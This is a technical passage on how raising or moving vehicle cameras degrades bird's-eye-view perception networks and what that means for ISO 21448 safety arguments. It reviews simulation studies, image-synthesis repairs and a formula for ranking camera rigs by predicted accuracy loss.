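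Some of the evidence from the car should still apply to the van. The rate of missed objects is the rate at which objects appear multiplied by the probability that the system misses one. Pedestrians presumably step out in front of vans about as often as in front of cars on the same streets, so the developer can reasonably reuse the car's figure for how often they appear. The probability of a miss depends on the camera, and replaying the car's recordings through the van's software would not update it, because those images were recorded from a height of 1.65 m.

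Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios, for which ISO recommends exploration on real roads and long-term fleet tests. A permanent change such as a raised camera is easier to test this way than a rare event, because the van exposes the network to the new height from the first metre. A fleet might drive for years before it met two people carrying a mirror. If the error causes frequent needless braking, the test drivers will notice it on the first day. They are much less likely to discover a failure that also requires a rare kind of road or vehicle.

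### Who has to know a scenario

The car's test catalogue contains the scenario "a vehicle ahead stops at a junction in daylight", filed in area 1 as known and not hazardous. The description does not mention the camera, so the developer can copy it unchanged into the van's catalogue. The "not hazardous" label then carries over too, although it is based on a test with the camera at 1.65 m.

Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people usually interpret "unknown" in ISO 21448 as unknown to the engineers, although things can also be unknown to the vehicle and its machine-learning models. They also distinguish an "unknown unknown", which lies outside someone's knowledge, from an "unknown known", which lies within that knowledge but which nobody has identified. In their example, engineers know that pedestrians differ in race but assume the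 detector works equally well for everyone. If it doesn't, its failures are unknown knowns for the engineers.

The raised camera fits this scheme closely:

- For the engineers, the height is on the drawing. Its effect on the network is an unknown known if they have the geometry to work it out and never do.
- The vehicle may have the correct distance from its radar and ignore it because the software gives priority to the camera. Madala and Do describe the same situation with a lidar and call it an unknown known for the vehicle.
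- For the network, images from 2.10 m are an unknown unknown, because its training data contained none. It may handle them correctly anyway, since networks generalise to some extent.

In ISO 21448, "known" refers to what the engineers know, because the label is meant to identify scenarios that somebody can test and address. Even if the camera's height is on a drawing, the scenario is known only if the engineers recognised that the height could affect the result and then evaluated the system at that height.

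The copied entry doesn't meet this test. If the scene includes the vehicle's own properties, as ISO allows, the van at the junction is a new, unexamined scenario that belongs in area 3 or 4. If the scene doesn't include them, the scenario is known but its safety on the van is unknown, and none of the four areas covers that case. The developer should treat the entry as potentially hazardous until a test with the camera at 2.10 m supports the old label. In ISO's 2021 draft, the title of clause 10 limited it to known hazardous scenarios (area 2). The published title, "Evaluation of known scenarios", leaves more room for revisiting scenarios in area 1.

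Patel and Jung's experiments support renewed testing, although they used lidar and did not move any sensor. Their detectors rejected detections above an uncertainty cut-off, which Patel and Jung chose to keep the share of wrong detections among the rest below a limit. When they counted every frame as an independent observation, some cut-offs let that share exceed the limit when carried over from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, or between two separately trained detectors. In rain, a common measure of how well the uncertainty values separate right from wrong detections had not fallen, so it did not reveal the problem.

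Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target under one condition is evidence that it will be met under another only after a test under that second condition. They also point out that ISO's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment. Frames from the same drive resemble each other, so the sample size should be the number of recordings, not frames. By that count, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that any limit was met. A developer who tests the van on many thousands of frames from a few drives would have the same problem.

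### Release and operation (clauses 12 and 13)

Finally, the developer reviews the results and argues that the system is acceptably safe, which leads to a recommendation for or against release. The reviewers can judge the van properly only if every result is listed with the sensor configuration that produced it. Otherwise, a large number of test results from the car can look like evidence that the van is safe.

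ISO added clause 13, on operation, in the 2022 edition. The clause requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, including checking whether the estimate of residual risk was right. A fleet-wide average could hide the van's problem. If vans make up 5% of the distance driven and brake needlessly ten times as often as cars, the fleet average rises by only 45%. Separate figures for each camera height would show the difference.

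The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, so it could still treat sensor positions more explicitly.

### Four ways for a camera to move

A new platform is only one reason why a camera might end up at a different height. The best classification depends on the cause:

| Change | Most suitable classification | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Production tolerance, such as a bracket 1 cm too high | Part of the original design, or an insufficiency of specification if no range exists | State the range and test at both ends |
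| Raised suspension | Triggering condition if the height can change during use, otherwise a new configuration | Test every height the vehicle can adopt, or disable the function at some of them |
| New platform, such as the van | New design | Return to clause 5 and renew the evidence |
| Camera displaced in service, or a new windscreen | Fault or triggering condition, depending on the cause | Detect the change, suspend the function, recalibrate and check that the new position is within the tested range |

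If the manufacturer sells the vehicle with adjustable-height suspension, the case is straightforward because camera height varies in normal use, much as rain does. Responsibility is less clear if the owner fits a lifting kit. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate alterations to the system. Fitting the kit is deliberate, but the owner wants more ground clearance and may not know that raising the camera matters. Whether the kit alters "the system" depends on where the developer draws the system's boundary.

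It is also hard to decide which standard covers a displaced camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists misalignment between sensors as a fault and mechanical vibration as a cause. But ISO 26262 covers only faults in electrical and electronic systems, which excludes a bent bracket or a correctly fitted windscreen that refracts light slightly differently. ISO 21448 does mention that the windscreen's optical properties can matter for a camera. Unless the developer assigns these cases to someone, the teams responsible for the two standards may each assume that the other is handling them.

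### What recalibration establishes

Carmakers deal with displaced cameras mainly by recalibrating them. Tesla's Cybertruck instructions, *Calibrating Cameras*, tell owners to clear the stored calibration if a camera has shifted, for example after a camera or windscreen replacement. The vehicle then calibrates itself, typically over 20 to 25 miles of driving, and features that depend on the calibration are unavailable until it finishes. Calibration is fastest on a straight road with several lanes and clear markings, and Tesla advises owners to book a service appointment if it has not finished after about 100 miles in those conditions.

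Suspending the features is a functional restriction of the kind clause 8 describes. It is sensible because a wrong calibration can cause large errors even in a good network. The procedure measures the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Researchers are working on ways to check such measurements before a vehicle relies on them. In *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), software compares a camera image with lidar data to estimate how far the stored pose is off. The vehicle adopts the correction only if the estimate passes two checks, and otherwise keeps the old pose. One check repeats the search from several starting points, and the other tests whether the estimate is consistent over time.

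Even if the van calibrates itself and correctly finds that its camera is at 2.10 m, the network may still be unable to interpret images from that height. Many networks never receive the height as an input, and the detectors of Kumar and colleagues barely improved when they did.

The measurement would be more useful if the software compared it with the range of heights at which the developer had tested the network. That check would accept a camera that had slipped by 5 mm but reject one at 2.10 m. Tesla's instructions don't mention such a range, though the software may apply one.

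### Writing a height limit into the ODD

A limit of this kind needs numbers, and a recent proposal for image noise, *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), shows how a developer might obtain them. The researchers, both at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, an openly available driving model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. They altered the images from 1,996 recorded clips of real driving in eight ways, including four strengths of random noise (10, 30, 50 and 70), fog, and changes in brightness. They defined the tolerable noise for each driving scenario as the highest strength at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its normal value.

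The noise limit across all the clips was 50, but it varied by scenario. It was 50 for lane keeping and following another vehicle, and 70, the strongest noise tested, for passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections. For edging to the right around an obstacle it was 30, although that figure came from just seven clips.

Noise tolerance was a poor predictor of how severe failures were. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the runs in which the disturbance had changed the model's written explanation and sorted them into six bands by how far the planned path had moved. At stop signals, 11.8% of these runs fell into the two worst bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. They therefore propose two numbers for each scenario in the ODD, a noise limit and a share of severe failures. They assign the noise limit to clauses 5.2 (specification) and 7.3 (triggering conditions), the share of severe failures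 to clause 6.4, and both together to clause 6.5 as an acceptance criterion. Both numbers then form part of the argument for release under clause 12.

The idea is better than the numbers. The confidence interval for lane keeping runs from 10 to 70, the entire range tested. For the classified clips as a whole, the limit was 50 only because noise of strength 70 exceeded the permitted error by 5 mm (2.214 m against 2.209 m). A percentage budget also allows more extra error in scenarios where the model already performs badly, about 37 cm at stop signals compared with 20 cm in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the 15% arbitrary and the analysis exploratory, and they had no collision data to show whether the severe bands were dangerous.

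A developer could define a height limit in the same way, as the range within which the network's error stays inside a budget for each scenario. The range would need both an upper and a lower limit, since a low camera causes different hazards from a high one. Height is easier to measure than noise. A workshop can use a tape, and calibration can check the height again on the road, whereas a vehicle has to estimate noise continuously from the images.

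Limits on camera height would be harder to obtain than limits on noise. The developer can quickly add noise to existing recordings, but can't turn them into true views from 45 cm higher, and so would need simulation or new drives at several heights. When noise rises above its limit, the vehicle can slow down or hand over control until the image clears. But a van's camera stays at the same height, so if it is too high for edging around parked cars, the developer would have to remove that manoeuvre from the van or retrain the network.

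Even one rough range for all scenarios would be useful. According to a note in ISO 21448, "designed" in the definition of the ODD means "specified". If the car's ODD included "front camera height 1.50 to 1.80 m", the developer would have to change the specification before fitting the system to the van. The project manager could then no longer record that the function was unmodified, and the process would restart at clause 5.

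## Cameras moved in simulation: the NVIDIA viewpoint study and proposed repairs

Real driving datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a camera's position, but a simulator can replay the same scene with only the camera moved. Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities used simulation this way for an early controlled test of that effect in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation* (2023).

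### Thirty-six datasets from one simulator

The researchers rendered 36 datasets in CARLA. One used the source rig, a single front camera with the position and lens of a camera in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Ten datasets changed the camera's yaw (its sideways rotation), ten its pitch and ten its height, and five changed pitch and height together. Yaw and pitch ranged from −20 to +20 degrees in steps of 4. The researchers raised the camera by up to 30 inches (76 cm) in steps of 3 inches and never lowered it.

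The researchers trained two bird's-eye-view networks on 25,000 images from the source rig and tested them on 5,000 images from each rig, taken in a part of the simulated world that the training images did not show. The networks marked vehicles on a top-down map and were scored by intersection over union (IoU). For every rig, the researchers also trained an "oracle", a copy of the network that learned from that rig's own images. The oracle's score also drops when a view is harder in itself, so a drop in the source network's score alone is due to the configuration shift.

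Both networks lost accuracy quickly after even small changes in viewpoint. The mildest effect was from camera height on Lift-Splat-Shoot, the older network. Cross View Transformers (CVT) lacked this tolerance for height changes. The oracles scored better with higher cameras, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain, so the extra height did not make the task harder.

Klinghoffer and colleagues plot these results as curves but give exact scores for a second experiment, in which they trained CVT on 30,000 real images from a saloon car and tested it in DRIVE Sim, NVIDIA's more realistic simulator. The IoU was 0.170 with the camera in its original place. It fell to 0.094 with the camera 0.2 m higher and to 0.003 with the camera 0.8 m higher. The camera on the van from the previous section is 0.45 m higher, which is between these two heights.

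The NVIDIA study reports a 17% drop in IoU for 10 degrees less pitch. This presumably means percentage points, since the printed scores for that angle fall from 0.170 to 0.014, a loss of 15.6 points, or more than 90% of the score.

The supplement to *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* attributes the poor starting score of 0.170 to the test images, most of which contain only a few, distant vehicles. The same network scored 0.245 on real images with more vehicles. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how steeply accuracy falls when the camera moves than of how well a production system would perform.

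The supplement also reports that, on unfamiliar rigs, the network tended to mark vehicles close to the car where there were none. In the van, such errors could cause needless braking.

### Why correct calibration is not enough

Both networks receive the camera's calibration, so they had the correct new position and failed anyway. In Lift-Splat-Shoot, it is easy to see which part of the calculation adapts to the new position. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, designed the network to accept any arrangement of cameras. It builds its map in three steps:

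1. An image network processes each picture separately. For each position in the picture, it outputs a list of numbers $c$ that describes the content and a probability $\alpha_d$ for each distance $d$ from 4 to 45 m, in steps of 1 m.
2. The software uses the calibration to work out the line of sight through that position. It places the description at every distance along the line, weighted by the probability of that distance: $c_d = \alpha_d\,c$.
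3. It adds up everything that falls into the same half-metre square of the map, regardless of height above the road. A second network then turns the map into marked vehicles.

The calibration is used only in step 2, which is pure geometry and has no weights to train. If the camera turns by 10 degrees, so do the lines of sight. But the network computes $c$ and $\alpha_d$ from the image alone, using weights trained on the old viewpoint.

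Suppose the van's image network again gives the highest probability to a distance of about 31 m for a car that is 40 m away. The software follows the correct line of sight from the camera's true height of 2.10 m, so it places the car's tyres 31 m away and 45 cm above the road. Step 3 then removes the 45 cm height error but leaves the 9 m distance error.

Klinghoffer and colleagues attribute Lift-Splat-Shoot's tolerance of height changes to this vertical summing. This can only be part of the explanation, because summing does not correct distances. The distance estimates must also have stayed more accurate than the fixed-height formula predicts, although the study did not measure them separately.

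Philion and Fidler had already tested their network on an unfamiliar camera rig. They trained it on nuScenes and tested it on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Its IoU for cars was 21%, compared with 43% when it was trained on Lyft's own data. A network without the built-in geometry scored 7%, compared with 31% when trained on Lyft's data. The geometry clearly helped, but the network that used it still scored only about half as high as it did with Lyft training. Some of that gap may be due to the change of city.

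They also found that adding random errors to the calibration during training made the network more tolerant of large calibration errors. This helps when a camera has moved and its stored position is out of date. The van has the opposite problem, since its calibration is correct but its images are unfamiliar to the network.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, reached a similar diagnosis for detectors moved between datasets. They attribute the loss jointly to the distance estimates and the image features.

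CVT instead feeds the calibration values into the trained part of the network, which has to learn how to use them. In the CARLA experiment, every training image had the same calibration, and CVT learned to ignore it, so its drop in performance there came from the unfamiliar images. This supports *GenDepth*'s explanation for depth networks trained on a single rig.

The calibration values in the real recordings varied slightly because of small errors, and CVT did learn to use them, with arguably worse results. With the camera 0.8 m higher, the IoU was 0.003 when the network received the correct calibration. When Klinghoffer and colleagues instead gave it the training rig's calibration, which was now false, the IoU rose to 0.170, the same as for the unmoved camera. Nearly all of the drop in IoU at that height therefore came from the correct calibration, probably because its values lay far outside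 the narrow range in the training data.

A network that assumes a fixed camera height would probably not produce this result. If the saloon's camera sat at about 1.5 m, raising it by 0.8 m would make such a network place every vehicle about a third too near, and few of the areas it marked as vehicles would overlap the true ones. CVT may have relied more on apparent size to judge distance, but it is hard to be sure because its reference score was only 0.170.

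### Synthesising training images from the new viewpoint

Klinghoffer and colleagues proposed turning old recordings into training images for the new rig. Their program estimates the distance of every point in a recorded image, uses those distances to build a three-dimensional mesh, projects the image onto it and renders the view from the new camera position. The original labels remain usable because they give each vehicle's position in three dimensions. They then trained CVT on a mixture of original and transformed images.

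The method requires the developer to know the target camera's position and angle, since each trained network is meant for one target rig. The original vehicles must also have carried a lidar, because the distance estimator learned from lidar measurements. The source images came from a wide 120-degree lens, and the researchers cropped the results to 50 degrees, which kept the empty edges of the shifted view out of the final images.

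The table gives the IoU for each target rig in DRIVE Sim. The first two columns of scores are for the network trained only on the source rig.

| Change to the camera | Correct calibration | Old calibration | Trained with synthesised views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.170 | – |
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 |
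| Moved 1.5 m lengthwise | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 |
| 0.2 m higher | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 m higher | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 |

The method recovered essentially all of the IoU lost by moving the camera. The first and last columns of scores average 0.030 and 0.177, and the unmoved camera scored 0.170. According to the abstract, the method recovers on average 14.7% of the IoU otherwise lost, but 14.7 is the difference between the two column averages in percentage points, not a share of the loss.

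The headline figure somewhat overstates the gain from the synthesised images, because the old calibration alone brings the average to 0.133 without any retraining. The researchers also trained three versions for each rig, with 25%, 50% or 100% of the images transformed, and reported the one that scored best. The best version never used 100%, most likely because the rendered images contain flaws. Image quality was lowest for large changes in height, although the score at 0.8 m was the highest in the table.

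### UniDrive's virtual cameras

*UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) leaves the new vehicle's cameras in place and converts their images, as the vehicle drives, into those that a standard set of virtual cameras would have recorded. The network receives only these virtual images, both in training and on the road, so in principle one network can serve every vehicle.

To fill in a pixel of a virtual image, the software must locate the point in the world that the pixel shows. It has no distance measurement, so it treats the point as flat road and calculates the distance with the ground-contact formula. If the result exceeds a set threshold, it instead places the point on a curved wall at the threshold distance. It then copies the colour from where that point appears in the real camera's image. Where several real cameras cover the point, it blends their colours.

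The conversion is exact for flat road. If the real camera is at 2.10 m and the virtual one at 1.65 m, a tyre 40 m away appears in the virtual image at the row where a camera at 1.65 m would have recorded it. A network that uses that row to estimate distance then gets the right result.

Anything that stands up from the road comes out distorted. For a point on the back of a car, 10 m ahead and 1 m above the road, the virtual camera's line of sight would continue to the road 25 m ahead. If the threshold is further away than 25 m, the software copies whatever the real camera recorded in the direction of that piece of road. The real camera is 2.10 m up, so its line of sight in that direction crosses the back of the car at a height of 1.27 m. The virtual image therefore shows a part of the car 27 cm above the correct one, although the tyres are in the right place. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026),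 in *CoIn3D*, criticise image warping for this kind of distortion and for losing resolution.

Li and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA with eight camera arrangements and BEVFusion-C, the camera-only version of an established detector. The table shows mean average precision (mAP, in per cent) after training on one arrangement of six cameras, each with an 80-degree field of view.

| Test rig | BEVFusion-C | With UniDrive |
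|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Six 80° cameras, placed differently | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Five 75° cameras | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Six 60° cameras | 1.8 | 59.6 |
| Four 95° cameras | 3.8 | 55.9 |

Changing the lenses caused most of the drop in the detector's score. Moving the cameras while keeping their field of view lowered it by only a few points in this test. In a separate test of camera height, Li and colleagues trained at 1.6 m and tested at 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 m. The unmodified detector lost more than 10 points, and the UniDrive version lost 3.

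The method always needs each vehicle's calibration. It also needs a list of rigs in advance, because Li and colleagues use a search program to choose the positions and lenses of the virtual cameras. The program projects the corners of labelled vehicles into the virtual images, measures how far each corner lands from its true direction, and minimises the total error across all the listed rigs, giving distant corners more weight. When the researchers skipped the search and put every virtual camera at the centre of the roof, the results still improved but favoured some rigs over others. All the evidence is from simulation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their camera arrangements do not cover every real one.

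### Rendering an SUV's recordings for a small car

In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz (2025) introduced CamShift, a dataset made in the CARLA simulator that reproduces the change in camera positions from a sport utility vehicle (SUV) to a subcompact. Two sets of six cameras on the same simulated vehicle record each of the 850 scenes simultaneously. The subcompact's cameras sit 50 cm lower than the SUV's, 90 cm closer together from front to back and 20 cm closer from left to right. Both sets have the same lenses and record the same traffic, so any difference in accuracy must come from the camera positions.

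The pipeline converts SUV recordings into subcompact ones by training a neural radiance field for each scene, a network that stores the scene's shape and colour and can render it from any viewpoint. The network represents moving objects separately from the background, which requires labelled boxes around those objects. After training, the pipeline renders the original SUV views and compares them with the real images. If they match well enough, it renders the scene again from the subcompact's cameras, whose positions and lens properties the developer must specify.

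The table gives the mAP of six detectors on the subcompact's images, by training data. BEVFormer-S is a single-frame version of BEVFormer.

| Detector | Subcompact images | SUV images | Rendered subcompact images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
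| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

The repair cut the average loss from 18.5 points to 7.8. Among the vehicles the detectors found, the shift added 0.34 m to the average position error without the repair and 0.09 m with it. Losses were about as large in the other direction, from subcompact to SUV, so neither height was simply worse to train on.

The detectors varied widely around the average, depending on how each one uses calibration. PETR and StreamPETR lost the most. Like CVT, they add position information derived from the calibration to the image features and rely on the network to learn how to use it. BEVDet projects estimated distances onto the map, as Lift-Splat-Shoot does, and it lost 12.5 points, so vertical summing gave it only limited protection. The two versions of BEVFormer lost 8 to 10 points. They start from fixed points in the space around the vehicle, use the calibration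 to find where each point appears in the images, and collect the features there, so they don't need a distance estimate for each pixel. On the subcompact, BEVFormer without the rendering repair scored higher than every other type of detector with it.

The repair raised BEVDet's score by 0.1 points, and the rendered images seem to be the obstacle. When Embacher and colleagues trained BEVDet on renderings of the SUV's own views, with every camera in its correct place, it scored 24.6 on ordinary SUV images, compared with 44.2 after training on ordinary images. Rendering removed the difference in viewpoint between training and use but introduced a difference of similar size between rendered and ordinary images.

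### What a repair adds to the safety argument

Each of these repairs is a modification under clause 8 of ISO 21448, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation, including the new component. NVIDIA's *Using Synthetic Data to Address Novel Viewpoints for Autonomous Vehicle Perception* recommends checking that synthesised images accurately represent the real world before using them for training. The check it describes uses DRIVE Sim because there are no real images from the new viewpoints, so the developer also has to justify trusting the simulator.

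CamShift shows that a renderer can pass a quality test on the original viewpoint and still perform noticeably worse on the new viewpoint it is meant to reproduce. A real fleet has only the SUV's images to compare renderings with, so the pipeline's quality test covers only the SUV's viewpoint. In the simulator, Embacher and colleagues could also compare the subcompact renderings with ground-truth images. The subcompact renderings were 2.9 decibels worse on a standard measure of image error, which corresponds to nearly twice the mean squared error.

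Synthesised images also make poor test data for a network that trained on similar ones. If the renderer's distance estimates put tyres slightly too low in the picture, the network will learn the same error, and a test on images from that renderer will not reveal it. For the van, the developer could reasonably train on synthesised views from 2.10 m, but should use a real camera at that height to collect the evidence for release. Collecting that evidence takes fewer recordings than training would.

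UniDrive raises a further difficulty because it runs in every vehicle, on every frame. Its assumption of flat ground is a potential functional insufficiency, and hill crests and steep ramps are obvious candidates for triggering conditions. A developer who adopts it also has to retrain the network on virtual images, which can worsen results even on the original rig, where there was no problem. When the original rig had six 60-degree cameras, its mAP fell from 69.3 to 64.6. After retraining, the passenger car's existing evidence would apply to a network that the car no longer uses.

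All three repairs target rigs that somebody has listed, so none of them would have revealed the gap in the passenger car's specification. The few results so far on unlisted rigs are better than one might expect. Klinghoffer and colleagues trained CVT on original images and on views synthesised for a pitch of +5 degrees. Its IoU at −10 degrees was 0.147, although its training data included no views pitched in that direction, compared with 0.014 for the network trained on the source rig alone. A network trained on a mixture of four viewpoints averaged 0.178 on viewpoints outside the mixture.

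Kuang and colleagues go further by rendering training images for randomly chosen camera configurations, so the developer specifies a range of configurations instead of a particular vehicle. They report better performance when a model is trained on one real-world dataset and tested on another, using nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft, although these datasets differ in more than their cameras.

Somebody must still choose the range's limits, and good scores at a few points inside or outside it do not establish the score at 2.10 m. A developer could estimate the likely loss from calibration data alone to decide which rigs to test first, as *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) proposes.

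## Fourteen camera rigs: predicting which changes do harm

A manufacturer with a dozen vehicle models would like to know which ones its perception network will handle poorly before it builds and tests a camera rig on each. In June 2026, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology proposed a formula that ranks rigs by likely difficulty, using only the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view. Their paper, *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, also describes the simulated benchmark on which they tested the formula.

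### The same traffic seen by 14 rigs

The benchmark, Plentiful CARLA Camera Rigs, contains 115 scenes of 30 seconds each. Bader and colleagues recorded how everything in the simulated traffic moved, then replayed those movements for each of 14 rigs.

Six of the rigs are a base version and five variants of it. The base version has eight cameras on an SUV, each with a 65-degree field of view. Each variant changes one thing: the cameras' positions, directions, field of view (to 90 degrees) or number (to six or ten). The other eight rigs differ in several ways at once, as real vehicles do. One is a sports car with four 120-degree cameras, and another is a heavy goods vehicle with cameras on its roof.

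The researchers trained four detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. Two of them, BEVDet and PETR, also took part in the CamShift experiments. The camera-only version of BEVFusion builds its map in the same way as BEVDet, and Fast-BEV projects image features into a three-dimensional grid. For a detector that trained on rig $i$ and runs on rig $j$, the relative generalisation gap is the share of its original score that it loses:

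$$\Delta_{i\to j}=\frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{i\to i}-\mathrm{mAP}_{i\to j}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{i\to i}}$$

A detector that scores 0.16 on its own rig and 0.04 on another has a gap of 75%.

This gap also includes any difference in how hard detection is on the two rigs. Suppose the new rig has such a poor view that even a detector trained on it would score only 0.12. A detector from the old rig that also scores 0.12 has a gap of 25%, although the shift did it no harm. The 2023 viewpoint study avoided this problem by training an oracle for every rig.

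BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR lost nearly all their accuracy when the field of view was outside their training data. A likely reason is that a new lens distorts more of the cues used to judge distance than a raised camera does. Every image in the benchmark is 1,280 pixels wide, so widening the field of view from 65 to 90 degrees reduces the focal length from about 1,005 pixels to 640. A car then looks smaller, and its tyres appear closer to the horizon by the same factor. A network that still applies the old focal length places a car 20 m away at about 31 m, whether it judges distance by size or by vertical position. UniDrive, by Li and colleagues, also found that lens changes caused most of the accuracy loss in its experiments.

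The four detectors scored low on the rigs they were trained on. Averaged over all rigs, mAP was 0.163 for BEVFusion, 0.155 for BEVDet, 0.149 for PETR and 0.090 for Fast-BEV. In the CamShift experiments of Embacher and colleagues, BEVDet and PETR scored above 0.41 on their own rigs, but they had 700 training scenes. The Porsche benchmark has 80 scenes for training and validation together, and its detectors must also find traffic lights and signs. Low scores make the gaps noisy. If a detector scores 0.16 on its own rig, a chance difference of 0.02 on the other rig changes its gap by more than 12 percentage points.

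### Measuring the distance between two rigs

The formula is called Rig Contrastive Distance (RigCD). It describes each camera by its position $\mathbf{t}$, its orientation $\mathbf{r}$ and its field of view $f$, and compares two rigs in four steps:

1. For each possible pairing of a camera $i$ on one rig with a camera $j$ on the other, compute a cost from their differences: $C_{ij}=\lambda_t\lVert\mathbf{t}_i-\mathbf{t}_j\rVert+\lambda_r\,d(\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{r}_j)+\lambda_f\,|f_i-f_j|$. Here $d$ is the angle through which one camera must turn to face like the other, and the three $\lambda$ are weights.
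2. Pair off the cameras so that the total cost is as small as possible, and average the cost over the pairs. If one rig has more cameras, some stay unpaired.
3. Divide the difference in the number of cameras by the larger number. This is the count penalty.
4. Combine the two results as $\alpha$ times the average cost plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the count penalty.

A scale factor $K$ then converts the distance into a predicted gap. Bader and colleagues fitted $K$, $\alpha$ and the weights separately for each detector, using the gaps they had measured within the SUV family.

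For example, a car might have a front and a rear camera 4 m apart, both with 65-degree lenses. On a van, both cameras sit 0.45 m higher and the rear one has a 75-degree lens. With BEVDet's weights ($\lambda_t=2.43$, $\lambda_r=0.35$, $\lambda_f=0.23$), the two front cameras differ by 2.43 × 0.45, or about 1.1. The rear cameras differ by the same 1.1 plus about 2.3 for the lens, or 3.4 in total. The average is 2.2. Pairing front with rear would average about 12, so the program doesn't use that pairing. The count penalty is zero, and with $\alpha=0.68$ the distance is 1.5. Multiplying by $K=0.23$ gives a predicted loss of 35%. If the van also had a third camera that differed from the other two, the count penalty would be one third and the predicted loss would rise to 38%.

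### Whether position matters most

Bader and colleagues tested the formula on rigs they had not used to fit it, comparing the predicted order of the gaps with the measured order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR. The predictions are useful but far from perfect, since with roughly normally distributed values, a rank correlation of 0.72 means that about one in four pairs of gaps is predicted in the wrong order.

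For Fast-BEV, the correlation was only about 0.10. Bader and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RigCD does not reliably explain this detector's behavior. A failed fit seems more likely, because Fast-BEV's three weights and scale factor are all exactly 1, which suggests that the fitting program never changed the starting values. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59, and the other three detectors had correlations between 0.68 and 0.74.

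Position has by far the largest weight for the three detectors with a successful fit, followed by rotation and then field of view. Bader and colleagues conclude that differences in position are the main cause of trouble. But they also removed each component of the formula in turn and measured the rank correlation again, and two of the detectors contradict that conclusion:

| Rank correlation on unseen rig pairs | BEVDet | BEVFusion | PETR | Fast-BEV |
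|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Without position | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Without rotation | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Without field of view | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Without camera count | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

For BEVDet and BEVFusion, the ranking hardly changes without position but becomes much worse without field of view. Only PETR depends mainly on position.

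The weights are misleading because they multiply quantities in different units. RigCD uses the raw differences, which appear to be in metres for position, radians for rotation and degrees for field of view. A weight of 2.43 per metre looks ten times as important as 0.23 per degree. Yet cameras on two cars might differ in position by half a metre and in field of view by 25 degrees, and the lens then contributes nearly five times as much to the distance. To compare the factors fairly, one can put realistic changes into the fitted formula. These are the losses it predicts when every camera on a rig changes in the same way:

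| Change to every camera | BEVDet | BEVFusion | PETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m higher | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Turned by 10 degrees | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Field of view 90° instead of 65° | 89% | 90% | 76% |

By this measure, the lens matters most for all three detectors. The rotation figures look far too low. In the 2023 viewpoint study, Cross View Transformers lost more than 90% of its score when the camera pitched down by 10 degrees. That was a different network, but RigCD also doesn't distinguish pitch from yaw, and the researchers fitted its rotation weight to a single variant of the SUV rig.

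Bader and colleagues say that predicting absolute scores is challenging and somewhat unstable. For a change from 65 to 120 degrees, the formula predicts that BEVDet will lose 197% of its score, which is impossible. CamShift allows a rough check at smaller distances. Its SUV and subcompact rigs have the same lenses, and if the differences in length and width are split evenly, each camera moves by about 0.68 m. For that shift, the formula predicts a loss of 26% for BEVDet and 44% for PETR. The actual losses from SUV to subcompact, calculated as Bader and colleagues define them, were 33% and 68%. From subcompact to SUV, they were 39% and 77%, although RigCD is the same in both directions. The formula correctly identifies PETR as the more sensitive detector but predicts too small a loss in all four cases. Its weights came from other scenes and much weaker detectors, so exact agreement would have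 been surprising.

### Training on several rigs

Bader and colleagues also trained BEVFusion on a mixture of six rigs, with the same total amount of data as for a single rig. This improved the average result on unfamiliar rigs, though the best single training rigs still did better. They tested the mixture-trained detector on three other rigs. Compared with detectors trained on those rigs, it lost 38% on an SUV, 71% on a sports car and 48% on the heavy goods vehicle. The paper prints these figures with a minus sign, which by its own formula would mean a gain, but its discussion only makes sense if they are losses.

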